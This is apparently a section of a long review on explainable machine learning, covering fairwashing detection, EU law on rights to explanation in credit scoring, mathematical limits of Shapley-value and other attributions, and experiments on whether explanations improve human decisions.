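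*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini et al., 2022) proposed detecting fairwashing by looking at where a surrogate makes its mistakes. In the bank example, the fair-looking surrogate approves 65 of the 265 people in group B whom the model refused, or 25%, but none of the 200 it refused in group A. A surrogate built without fairwashing should spread its mistakes more evenly. The paper's program compares these error rates between the groups and reports fairwashing if the difference exceeds a threshold. In one test on the COMPAS data, halving a surrogate's gap quadrupled the difference in error rates.

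Choosing the threshold is difficult because an honest surrogate also understates unfairness. Suppose that in both groups it approves a share *T* of the people the model approved and a share *F* of those the model refused. Then

surrogate's gap = (*T* − *F*) × model's gap.

With *T* = 95% and *F* = 5%, a surrogate built without cheating has a gap of 0.117 when the model's gap is 0.13. The threshold has to allow for such differences, and a company that knows the threshold can exploit it. For one model with a gap of 0.214, Shamsabadi and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.2 let through a surrogate with no gap. A threshold of 0.1 still let through one with a gap of 0.107, half the true figure. In this case the method only limited how much a company could hide, though they describe it as robust to informed cheating.

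Their auditor also has the model's decisions and knows each complainant's group, which is enough to calculate approval rates of 60% and 47% directly, though complainants may not be typical of all customers. The method is therefore more useful for showing that an explanation is dishonest than for detecting an unfair model.

Direct measurement works only if the auditor sees the company's real decisions. A platform could connect auditors to a fair model while running a discriminatory one for everyone else, as Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023). They propose checking some of the platform's answers against a second source. On the income data, they had a 70% chance of detecting the deception when they cross-checked 127 of 750 queries, using a method that guessed gender from names with 94.2% accuracy.

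Customers could also pool their decisions and explanations and look for contradictions. If the bank tells one applicant that people with similar finances and two missed payments get refused, others who fit that description can say whether they were refused too. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) proved that finding contradictions this way can take an enormous number of cases when each explanation covers only a few people, as is common when there are many features. They concluded that campaign groups and other outsiders without access to the model could not reliably check such explanations, and that an auditor would need to see more of the model.

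### When the two sides have opposed interests

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) thought there was a more fundamental problem than detection. They distinguished cooperative settings, where everyone wants the explanation to be informative, from adversarial ones. The setting is cooperative when engineers debug their own model, and largely cooperative when doctors use a company's diagnostic program. It is adversarial when an applicant suspects a bank of discrimination, because a revealing explanation could help the applicant challenge the bank.

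People ask for explanations so that they can decide whether to trust a system, contest its decision or do better next time, and a false explanation doesn't help with any of these. People who expect to deal with each other again have a reason to be honest, because someone who gives bad explanations eventually loses the other person's trust. That incentive is missing when an applicant asks a bank for a single explanation.

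Bordt and colleagues also argued that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision, so a bank can mislead an applicant without violating any agreed standard. Explanation methods often disagree, so the bank can choose the method, settings and reference data that suit it. It also controls the exact shape of the model's decision boundary.

A regulator could reduce this freedom by prescribing the method, settings and reference data in advance. But the bank would still control the model and could alter it to suit the prescribed method, as Slack and colleagues did for LIME and SHAP. Penalties for false explanations would give the bank a reason to be honest only if somebody could prove an explanation was false.

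Bordt and colleagues therefore preferred to test decisions directly. They wrote that if society is unwilling to give companies any discretion, the only solution is to forbid black boxes and use interpretable or otherwise constrained models. This supports Rudin's conclusion without relying on her claim that post-hoc explanations must be wrong. But even an interpretable model protects applicants only if the company uses the model it publishes.

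### What European law requires

Goodman and Flaxman argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave people a right to an explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi soon objected that the right appears only in Recital 71, in the regulation's non-binding introductory text. The binding Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Where it permits such decisions, people can ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2017 Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles urged both sides to focus more on what the text required than on what to call the right.

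Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle the matter. The court has since clarified much of it in two cases about credit scores. In the first, a 2023 case about the German company SCHUFA, it held that producing a score is an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that this judgment did not determine what information people could demand.

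The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good. A court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), Vienna's administrative court then asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the rules, including those on trade secrets.

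The Court of Justice of the European Union gave its judgment on 27 February 2025. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that a person is entitled to an explanation of how the decision about them was made, and one that enables them to understand and challenge it. The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, according to the Swiss banking-law centre CDBF's summary, *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. Even if the information is a trade secret, the company must give it to a court or authority, which must then weigh the interests on each side.

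Leonelli complains that legal rights to explanation are weak guarantees because they do not require explanations to be faithful to the model. After this judgment, that seems too pessimistic for automated credit decisions in the EU, because a company that describes a fair-looking surrogate has not described the procedure it applied. The customer may still be unable to tell, but a court or authority that obtains the confidential details could check. This could provide the kind of access that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg thought auditors needed.

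Article 86 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act adds a separate right to an explanation of decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems and significantly harm a person's health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken", unless other EU law already provides this right. As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this article. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed later dates for the Act's requirements on high-risk systems.

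### Whether any company has been caught

The main studies of fairwashing used models that the researchers had trained themselves, and none identified a company that had fairwashed a model. Le Merrer and Trédan discuss one possible real example, the Facebook button that shows users why they are seeing an advertisement. Andreou and colleagues had found these explanations "incomplete" and potentially misleading, and suggested that a dishonest company could use such gaps to hide its real reasons. This is not evidence that Facebook was hiding discrimination. The finding against Dun & Bradstreet was that it had failed to provide information, not that it had given a false account of a biased model.

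The lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that fairwashing is rare, because outsiders seldom have the access needed to expose it.

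## What has been proved about the limits of post-hoc explanations

Rudin argued informally that post-hoc explanations must sometimes be wrong. Later proofs concern a different weakness. Even if a bank honestly gives an applicant an exactly computed explanation of its model's decision, that explanation may not show how the model treats anyone else. Much of this work began with SHAP, whose appeal rested on Lundberg and Lee's proof that only Shapley values have certain desirable properties.

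### Many Shapley values for one prediction

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argued that this proof settled less than people thought, because it does not specify what to assume about missing features. Researchers had made several different assumptions and got very different results.

One way to handle missing features is to guess them from the known ones. As the postcode example showed, this can give credit to a feature the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing in a linear model trained on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten features, but the other seven got credit too.

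Exact measurements cause another problem. If nobody else in the data has an applicant's exact income or exact debts, either figure alone identifies the applicant. The first feature considered then gets all the credit, and averaging over the possible orders gives every feature an equal share. In the diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise gave body mass index and sex identical credit.

Sundararajan and Najmi also found a gap in Lundberg and Lee's proof. A rule that always reveals the features in the same order has all three properties that Lundberg and Lee listed. In the earlier loan example, always revealing income first would give income 1/4 and the payment record 1/2, whereas SHAP gives each 3/8. Excluding such rules requires the further condition that features with the same role get the same credit.

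Baseline Shapley was proposed as a repair, so that features the model doesn't use get no credit. It compares the applicant with one chosen reference case and fills in missing features with that case's values. If the reference case has the applicant's age, age gets no credit either. The explanation can therefore be limited to things the applicant could change by choosing a reference case that matches the applicant on everything else.

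They proved that Baseline Shapley is the only method with a certain list of properties, and that integrated gradients is the only method with a slightly different list. Suppose a score is the smaller of two numbers, which are 5 and 1 for the applicant and both 0 in the reference case. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, which limits the score. Baseline Shapley gives each number 1/2, because neither raises the score without the other. (The paper prints 2.5 and −1.5, which does not follow from its own formula.) Both answers are reasonable, and a uniqueness proof doesn't help choose between them.

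### What the numbers fail to mean

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argued that both ways of filling in missing features cause problems. A method that ignores the known features when filling in the missing ones runs the model on unrealistic cases, the weakness that Slack and colleagues exploited. If the method instead estimates the missing features from the known ones, the credits depend on which columns count as separate features.

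Suppose the bank adds a column that repeats whether the applicant's income is sufficient. Every real applicant still gets the same score, but the credit for the payment record rises from 3/8 to 5/12. Each income column gets 1/6, so income's total falls from 3/8 to 1/3. If one column were a protected characteristic and the other a neutral feature that always matched it, two auditors could reach different figures for the same model.

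*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) offers a partial repair by using only the orders that reveal causes before their effects. A column that is only a consequence of another then gets no credit. Kumar and colleagues objected that the results depend heavily on how much one knows about the causes.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. Equally accurate models may rely on different members of a correlated pair, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them unless it leaves the pair unranked. A bank that retrains its model could therefore have to reverse its explanation even though the model's accuracy has not changed.

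Some of Kumar and colleagues' objections apply even if the features are unrelated. Suppose a score is the product of two independent features that both average zero. Someone with the values 10 and 0.1 scores 1, and SHAP credits each feature with 1/2, despite the difference in size. Now suppose the score is 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A person with *x* = 1 gets the highest possible score, 2. The average score is 0, so SHAP gives *x* a credit of +2, and the person might wrongly conclude that a higher *x* would help.

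*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) compares Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance, under which a feature is relevant to a decision if it belongs to some minimal set of facts that guarantees the decision. Suppose a bank approves applicants who have a sufficient income or are new customers, and rejects everyone else. For an existing customer with a sufficient income, the income alone guarantees approval, so being an existing customer is irrelevant. If half of all applicants have a sufficient income and, independently, half are existing customers, SHAP still gives being an existing customer a value of −1/8. The paper proves that an irrelevant feature can get a larger value than a relevant one in yes-or-no functions with any number of features.

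SHAP often doesn't give people the information they want, as Anna's questions about her loan showed. A defender could reply that it was only meant to divide the difference from an average correctly, not to provide logical reasons or advice.

### Attributions that are no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) turned such examples into a general theorem. It covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the credits it gives the features add up to the difference between the model's score and its average score. It is linear if, when the model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the credit it would get if its function were the whole model.

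Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone. If an applicant scores 0.6 and the average is 0.4, income gets a credit of 0.2. The score could be either rising or falling with income around this applicant, because the scores of people with very different incomes can bring the average to 0.4 in both cases. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same holds with many features. For any behaviour near the applicant and any credit, some model behaves that way and gives the feature that credit.

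So no rule for reading the credits can reliably tell rising models from falling ones. If a rule correctly identifies every rising model at least 70% of the time, it correctly identifies some falling model at most 30% of the time. Someone who ignored the credits and guessed "rising" 70% of the time would do as well. A credit of zero also doesn't mean that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials that had inferred from zero credit that rules for admitting patients had no effect.

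This result concerns the worst case and assumes that the model could be any function made of a few straight pieces, as a neural network could. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. In a family of simple polynomials with one random coefficient, the sign of the credit gave the wrong direction for more than a quarter of the models.

They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could show if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. No method did well on images, though those tests were about single pixels, which few people would ask about.

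They propose instead to choose a question and then test the model directly. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, and knows that the output never changes faster than the feature. By their formula, five random changes would detect such an effect 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so testing ten features together takes about 20,000 runs. These tests require access to the model, which an applicant who receives only a letter from the bank doesn't have.

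### When an explanation counts as informative

Bilodeau and colleagues showed that attributions can be insufficient for answering particular questions. Günther and colleagues asked whether an explanation of one prediction rules out any possibilities for the model's other predictions. Their paper first appeared in 2025 and was last revised in November 2026.

Let *F* be the set of models the bank might be using, given what the applicant already knows. For example, *F* could be all decision trees. When the applicant learns their score, they can discard every model that would have given a different one, leaving the set *F*_predict. The explanation then lets them discard models that would have had a different explanation, leaving the smaller set *F*_explain.

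Now take a random sample *S* of other people. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that a model in *F*_predict could give these people a pattern of scores that no model in *F*_explain could:

Pr(*F*_explain|*S* ⊊ *F*_predict|*S*) > 0

Here |*S* means the patterns of scores that a set of models can produce on the sample. The requirement is deliberately weak, since an explanation needs to rule out just one pattern. An explanation that only repeats the score is perfectly faithful but fails this requirement.

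However, ruling out some models is not always enough. A decision tree's score is constant between its cut-offs, so its derivative is almost always zero. The applicant learns from a zero derivative only that no cut-off lies exactly at their own values. Such a cut-off could be moved slightly without changing the score of anyone in the sample.

### Two models with the same SHAP values

A case with two yes-or-no features shows how much an explanation can leave undetermined. The left-hand model is the loan rule described earlier, and all four kinds of applicant are equally common.

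| Sufficient income | Clean record | Score in model *f* | Score in model *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0.5 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| No | No | 0 | −1 |

Both models have an average score of 1/4. For an applicant with both features, SHAP assigns 3/8 each to income and the record under either model. In *g*, revealing either feature first raises the expected score from 1/4 to 3/4, and revealing the other raises it to 1, so each feature gets (1/2 + 1/4)/2 = 3/8. But if the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0.4, *f* would refuse this applicant without a clean record, while *g* would still approve the loan. Because the SHAP values are the same for both models, they cannot be used to determine whether the applicant would still get the loan.

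The explanation still rules out many other models, so it is informative in Günther and colleagues' sense. Any model consistent with it must have an average score of 1/4 and treat the two features as interchangeable. The remaining models give some score *t* to people with only one feature and −2*t* to people with neither. If the applicant also knew that scores always lie between 0 and 1, *t* would have to be 0 and only *f* would remain. The same explanation can therefore settle the question for one person and leave it open for another who knows less about the model.

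### Results for four kinds of explanation

Günther and colleagues proved results for gradients, SHAP, counterfactuals and anchors. An anchor consists of a rule that covers the applicant, such as "income above £40,000 and no missed payments", and the rule's precision, which is the share of people it covers who get the same decision as the applicant.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
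|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even one with a limit on its slope | Slope and curvature both have known limits |
| SHAP | Any decision tree, or any sum of one tree per feature | The model is a tree with a known limit on its depth |
| Anchor | Any decision tree | The tree's depth has a known limit, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | Any decision tree or continuous function | The tree's depth has a known limit, or no closer case gets a different decision |

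A gradient can be uninformative even for a function that is almost a straight line, because small, rapid oscillations can change the slope a lot. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(1,000*x*) to a model's score never changes the score by more than 0.001, but it adds 1 to the slope at *x* = 0. A limit on curvature prevents such sudden changes of slope.

SHAP depends on scores much further from the applicant, but only on the average score and the scores of people who share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. If the features are continuous measurements, a random sample will contain no such people. A tree without a depth limit can then give the sample any scores and still produce the required SHAP values. A tree of depth *K* has at most 2^*K* end points, so a large enough sample takes up all of them and leaves none for adjusting the SHAP values.

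The result for sums of trees is surprising because SHAP works well on additive models. For these models, SHAP credits each feature with exactly what that feature adds to the score, minus its average contribution. But this credit gives only one point on the feature's curve, and the rest of the curve could have any shape. A reader of Caruana's pneumonia model, by contrast, can see the whole curve.

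A counterfactual gives a bank's applicant the model's decision for one other case, and even the cases closest to that one may get a different decision. If the counterfactual is guaranteed to be the nearest case with a different decision from the applicant's, every closer case must get the same decision as the applicant. Search programs used in practice rarely guarantee this. Searching along one feature at a time doesn't guarantee it either, because it misses cases that differ from the applicant in more than one feature. A limit on how quickly the model's score can change as the features change also makes counterfactuals informative, provided the bank reports the counterfactual's score.

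Collecting more explanations does not help. The negative results hold for any finite number of them, as long as anchors do not overlap.

### Whether real models are that complicated

These results hold even if the bank computes every explanation exactly and doesn't want to mislead anyone. But they concern tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave text and language models for later work. The standard of proof is also very strict, because it counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty. By that standard, an auditor who has seen 1,000 of a bank's decisions knows nothing about the next one, though the auditor could reasonably expect similar applicants to get similar decisions. Günther and colleagues would like to extend the theory to conclusions that are only probable.

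Every real tree has a limited depth, and every trained network has some limit on how fast its output can change. The theorems depend on whether the person reading the explanation knows that limit. But knowing a very loose limit is of little practical use. The proof for SHAP uses a sample big enough to fill every end point of the tree, which at a depth of 30 means more than a billion people. The definition distinguishes some information from none but does not measure how much there is.

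Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments are better evidence about real models. On eight standard datasets, training mostly did not produce networks simple enough for SHAP to answer their questions. They suspect that derivatives did better on tabular data because the networks trained on it were fairly simple, which fits Günther and colleagues' theory. Explanations can still be useful to an engineer who is looking for bugs and can check each suspicion by running the model.

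### Adding a guarantee of stability

For a gradient, the extra information about the model that Günther and colleagues recommend could be a distance *r* and a number *δ* such that, for any two cases *x* and *y* within *r* of the applicant,

‖gradient at *x* − gradient at *y*‖ ≤ *δ*‖*x* − *y*‖.

This guarantee limits the same ratio that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used to measure instability. With it, gradients become informative even if all one knows about the model is a limit on its slope.

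Suppose a bank tells an applicant that their score rises by 0.02 for each extra £1,000 of income. The applicant can't work out from this alone how a £5,000 raise would affect the score. But suppose the bank adds that this rate changes by at most 0.002 for every £1,000 within £5,000 of the applicant's income. Then the raise must increase the score by between 0.075 and 0.125, and the applicant can plan around that range if nothing else changes.

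Such a guarantee is not always available. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that attributions that change smoothly can give wrong advice near points where the right advice switches from raising a feature to lowering it. Someone also has to establish *r* and *δ* for a model with many features, and an applicant who distrusts the bank cannot check them.

A model can meet these conditions without being interpretable in Rudin's sense. A network with millions of weights may have a gentle slope and little curvature but still be impossible for a person to follow. Günther and colleagues consider informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, since people may be unable to use the information. Ulrike von Luxburg, a co-author of the paper, is due to discuss the results on 9 December at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2026. In her abstract, she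 proposes pairing explanations with "concrete, valid interpretations" so that the explanations are useful to people as well as formally informative.

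## Experiments on what explanations do for people

An informative explanation doesn't help someone who misreads or ignores it. Since 2018, researchers have run controlled experiments to test whether explanations, or models simple enough to follow, help people predict a model's output, catch its mistakes and make better decisions. The results have often been disappointing for both interpretable models and post-hoc explanations.

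### Apartment prices with a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and everyone with a model saw the same prediction. In the main design, the model used either two of the facts or all eight, and people saw either its formula or only its output. The two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

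In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of twelve New York apartments after practicing on ten. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's output. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box, even though people would have done better on average by copying the model.

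The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction, which was far too high. People who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave nearly the same results. In both experiments, people who saw the full eight-feature formula did worst at guessing the model's output and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments.

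In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they heard about the model, then revised their estimates. The researchers measured how much weight people gave to the advice:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who raises their price estimate from $800,000 to $1 million after seeing a prediction of $1.2 million scores 0.5. Neither showing the two-feature formula nor labeling the black box a "human expert" significantly changed how much weight people gave the prediction. This time, people who saw a formula corrected the predictions for unusual apartments as well as people who didn't see one.

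Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment's strange layout. They tested this in a fourth experiment with 800 people, some of whom saw a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people again did worse when they saw the formula, but with the warning, seeing the formula made no significant difference.

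These results count against interpretable models, since the formula was a complete and accurate account of the model. However, they concern people who use a model case by case. The researchers designed the misleading apartment by reading the formula and noticing how much it added for each bathroom. An auditor could find the fault the same way before anyone used the model, as Caruana and colleagues did with asthma.

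### What makes rules slow to use

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez and Kim, measured how different kinds of complexity in a set of rules affect people who use them. The rules described which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to work out a recommendation, check one, or say whether changing one fact would make a recommendation right or wrong. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of the 367 who met their criteria, mainly by passing practice questions.

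Each newly defined concept added about 6 seconds to the time people took to reach a correct answer. Each extra line added about 1 second, though this was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Repeating the same conditions in more lines had no significant effect. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept each time than when the rules named it and defined it separately. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed.

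At these rates, the earlier short loan list, with four lines and one invented concept, would add about 10 seconds, and the long list, with nine plain lines, would add about 9.

### Data scientists who misread their tools

Data scientists also struggle with explanations. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted income from census records and charts explaining it. Six had an additive model of the kind Caruana developed, and five had SHAP explanations of a black box made of many decision trees.

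The researchers tested whether participants would notice six common problems, most of which they had planted in the data. For example, they changed the recorded age to 38 for a tenth of the people with high incomes, which produced a false spike at that age. Only four participants noticed it. One saw that age 38 seemed to raise income, didn't know why, and concluded that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

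A survey of 197 data scientists then used the same model and charts. About half the participants saw manipulated charts that showed the least important features as the most important and vice versa. They had less confidence in the model than the other participants but considered it about as ready for use. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated its readiness highly. For each type of chart, no more than 5.6% could accurately say what the scores on the axis meant, and about half did not understand them at all.

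The additive model had advantages. Its users answered more factual questions about the charts correctly than SHAP's users, found the work less demanding, and were less confident in the model when the charts were manipulated. Its charts were faithful to the model by design, but people still accepted them without much thought. More experienced participants were less willing to deploy the model.

### Trust in a biased bail model

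The studies of fairwashing showed that a company could produce a fair-looking explanation of an unfair model. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether people would believe such an explanation. They asked 47 law students which facts a bail model should and should not use. The facts students most often ruled out were race and gender, and those they most often wanted used were past jail terms and past failures to appear in court.

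Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a rule-based model that did the opposite, using race and gender but neither of the two facts the students wanted. They also built three surrogates that closely imitated it. Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of the surrogates, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Uses race and gender? | Uses jail terms and missed court dates? | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
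|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First surrogate | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second surrogate | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third surrogate | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed only correlations. Each group had only about ten people, but the differences between groups were very large. The students' written reasons were mostly about whether race and gender appeared. This result is the clearest experimental support for Rudin's position, because the students who read the actual rules rejected the model.

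Six other students could question the model through an interactive program, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. A post-hoc method may therefore reveal a bias if users can choose the questions, though six people are too few to establish that.

### Proxy tasks and real decisions

Asking people to predict a model's output, or to say which explanation they prefer, is much easier than measuring their decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these easier measures lead to the same conclusions as measuring decisions. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals and two types of explanation from a simulated AI, which was wrong about a quarter of the meals. One type showed four similar meals for which the AI had fat-content data, and the other listed the main ingredients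 the AI had recognised.

In the proxy task, 183 people predicted whether the AI would say that a meal's fat content was above a certain percentage. They preferred explanations that showed similar meals to ones that listed ingredients, and trusted them more. In the real task, other participants saw the AI's answer and judged the fat content themselves. They preferred and trusted the lists of ingredients, but were better at noticing the AI's errors when they saw similar meals. For example, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which a person could discover by comparing the photographs.

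If Buçinca and colleagues had measured only trust and preference in the real task, they would have chosen the explanation that was worse at helping people catch errors. The proxy task required people to pay attention to the explanation, but someone making a real decision can skip it. The researchers also found that asking some people to think aloud as they made decisions could make them think harder than usual.

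Similarly, in the apartment experiments, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output, but their own estimates were no more accurate than other participants'. A good result on the forward-simulation tests that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed therefore does not guarantee better decisions.

### Teams of people and AI

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked whether explanations could help a person and an AI together do better than either alone. They noted that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone beat both the person and the team. They therefore used an AI about as accurate as their participants, on three datasets. The teams outperformed both the people and the AI working alone, but explanations did not add to the improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the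 AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

A little arithmetic shows why the AI's accuracy matters so much. For a yes-or-no decision, a team's accuracy is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*),

where *p* is the share of recommendations that are right, *a* is the share of right recommendations that people accept, and *b* is the share of wrong ones that they accept. Suppose an explanation raises both *a* and *b* by 10 percentage points. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the team's accuracy rises by 9 points. If the AI is right 60% of the time, it rises by only 2. Even a meaningless explanation would produce these gains if it made people readier to agree. To know whether an explanation helped people judge the AI, researchers have to report *a* and *b* separately.

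### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write explanations that are much easier to read than a chart of SHAP values. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether such explanations improve decisions. They asked 320 people to predict whether a student had passed a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

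None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw the neutral explanation than the prediction alone. An unplanned analysis suggested that explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones. About 30% of the people who saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who saw a persuasive explanation, a difference that was not significant. The extremely persuasive explanations did not increase agreement further and made people slower to decide.

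Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, got very different results from two kinds of task. The first was a visual puzzle in which people choose the panel missing from a grid of shapes. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence increased only after the explanation.

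In another experiment, 100 students solved ten puzzles each, and the AI was wrong about four of them. Students without AI were right 24.6% of the time, and the groups with AI were right 53.5% to 60.5% of the time. Adding a written explanation, a heat map or the AI's probabilities made no significant difference. When the AI was wrong, students with written explanations found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students with probabilities. However, the August 2026 revision of the paper reports that recovery from errors did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.055).

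The other task used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Eighty students answered ten questions each, and the AI was again right about six.

| What students saw | Accepted the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
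| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the last group was more accurate than the AI, and its members were better at both accepting right answers and correcting wrong ones. The gain in overall accuracy was significant. The result for correcting errors is less certain, because the paper gives the same test statistic for it as for accuracy, which may be a copying mistake.

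Cohen and colleagues suggest that words are better suited to explaining a verbal argument than a pattern of shapes. A student can compare an explanation of a logic question with the question and notice a flaw. But the two experiments also used different AI models, and the participants were all science and engineering students, so the type of task may not fully account for the difference in results. The benefit doesn't depend on the explanation being faithful, since a clear argument can help a student however the AI chose its answer.

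Researchers have also begun to train language models to write explanations that suit human decisions. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 1,277 people judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. In a pilot, explanations from some training methods seemed to push people towards answering "human". Such a push can improve judgments of human-written texts but worsen judgments of AI-written ones, so the main experiment allowed for different effects on the two kinds of text.

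### Where explanations have helped

Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations based on features or rules often help people no more than a prediction alone. They also cite studies that found benefits. In a mushroom-picking experiment at an art festival, explanations improved people's decisions. In a study by Martens and colleagues, people understood a model's reasoning much better from a story based on SHAP values than from the values themselves, but the story did not affect how often they agreed with the model.

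*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment on detecting deceptive texts and finds that all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. It attributes most of the possible benefit to helping people use information already in the input. If so, explanations should help most when they point to evidence people can check for themselves but would otherwise miss. The results for logic questions and photographs of similar meals fit this idea.

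The largest summary of the evidence is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new experiments appear. In October 2026 it covered 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

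The improvement over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. The analysis also compares people helped by the AI with people working alone, so it cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the AI's answer.

People also have to make the effort to use explanations. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations and links to sources can make people less likely to accept wrong answers from language models, although few people look closely at the sources. Asking people for their own answer first can get them to think about a case. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people did best when they had to make a preliminary decision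 before seeing the AI's recommendation. The third apartment experiment also asked people for their own answer first, and in that experiment seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

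## Surveys of published papers and of practitioners

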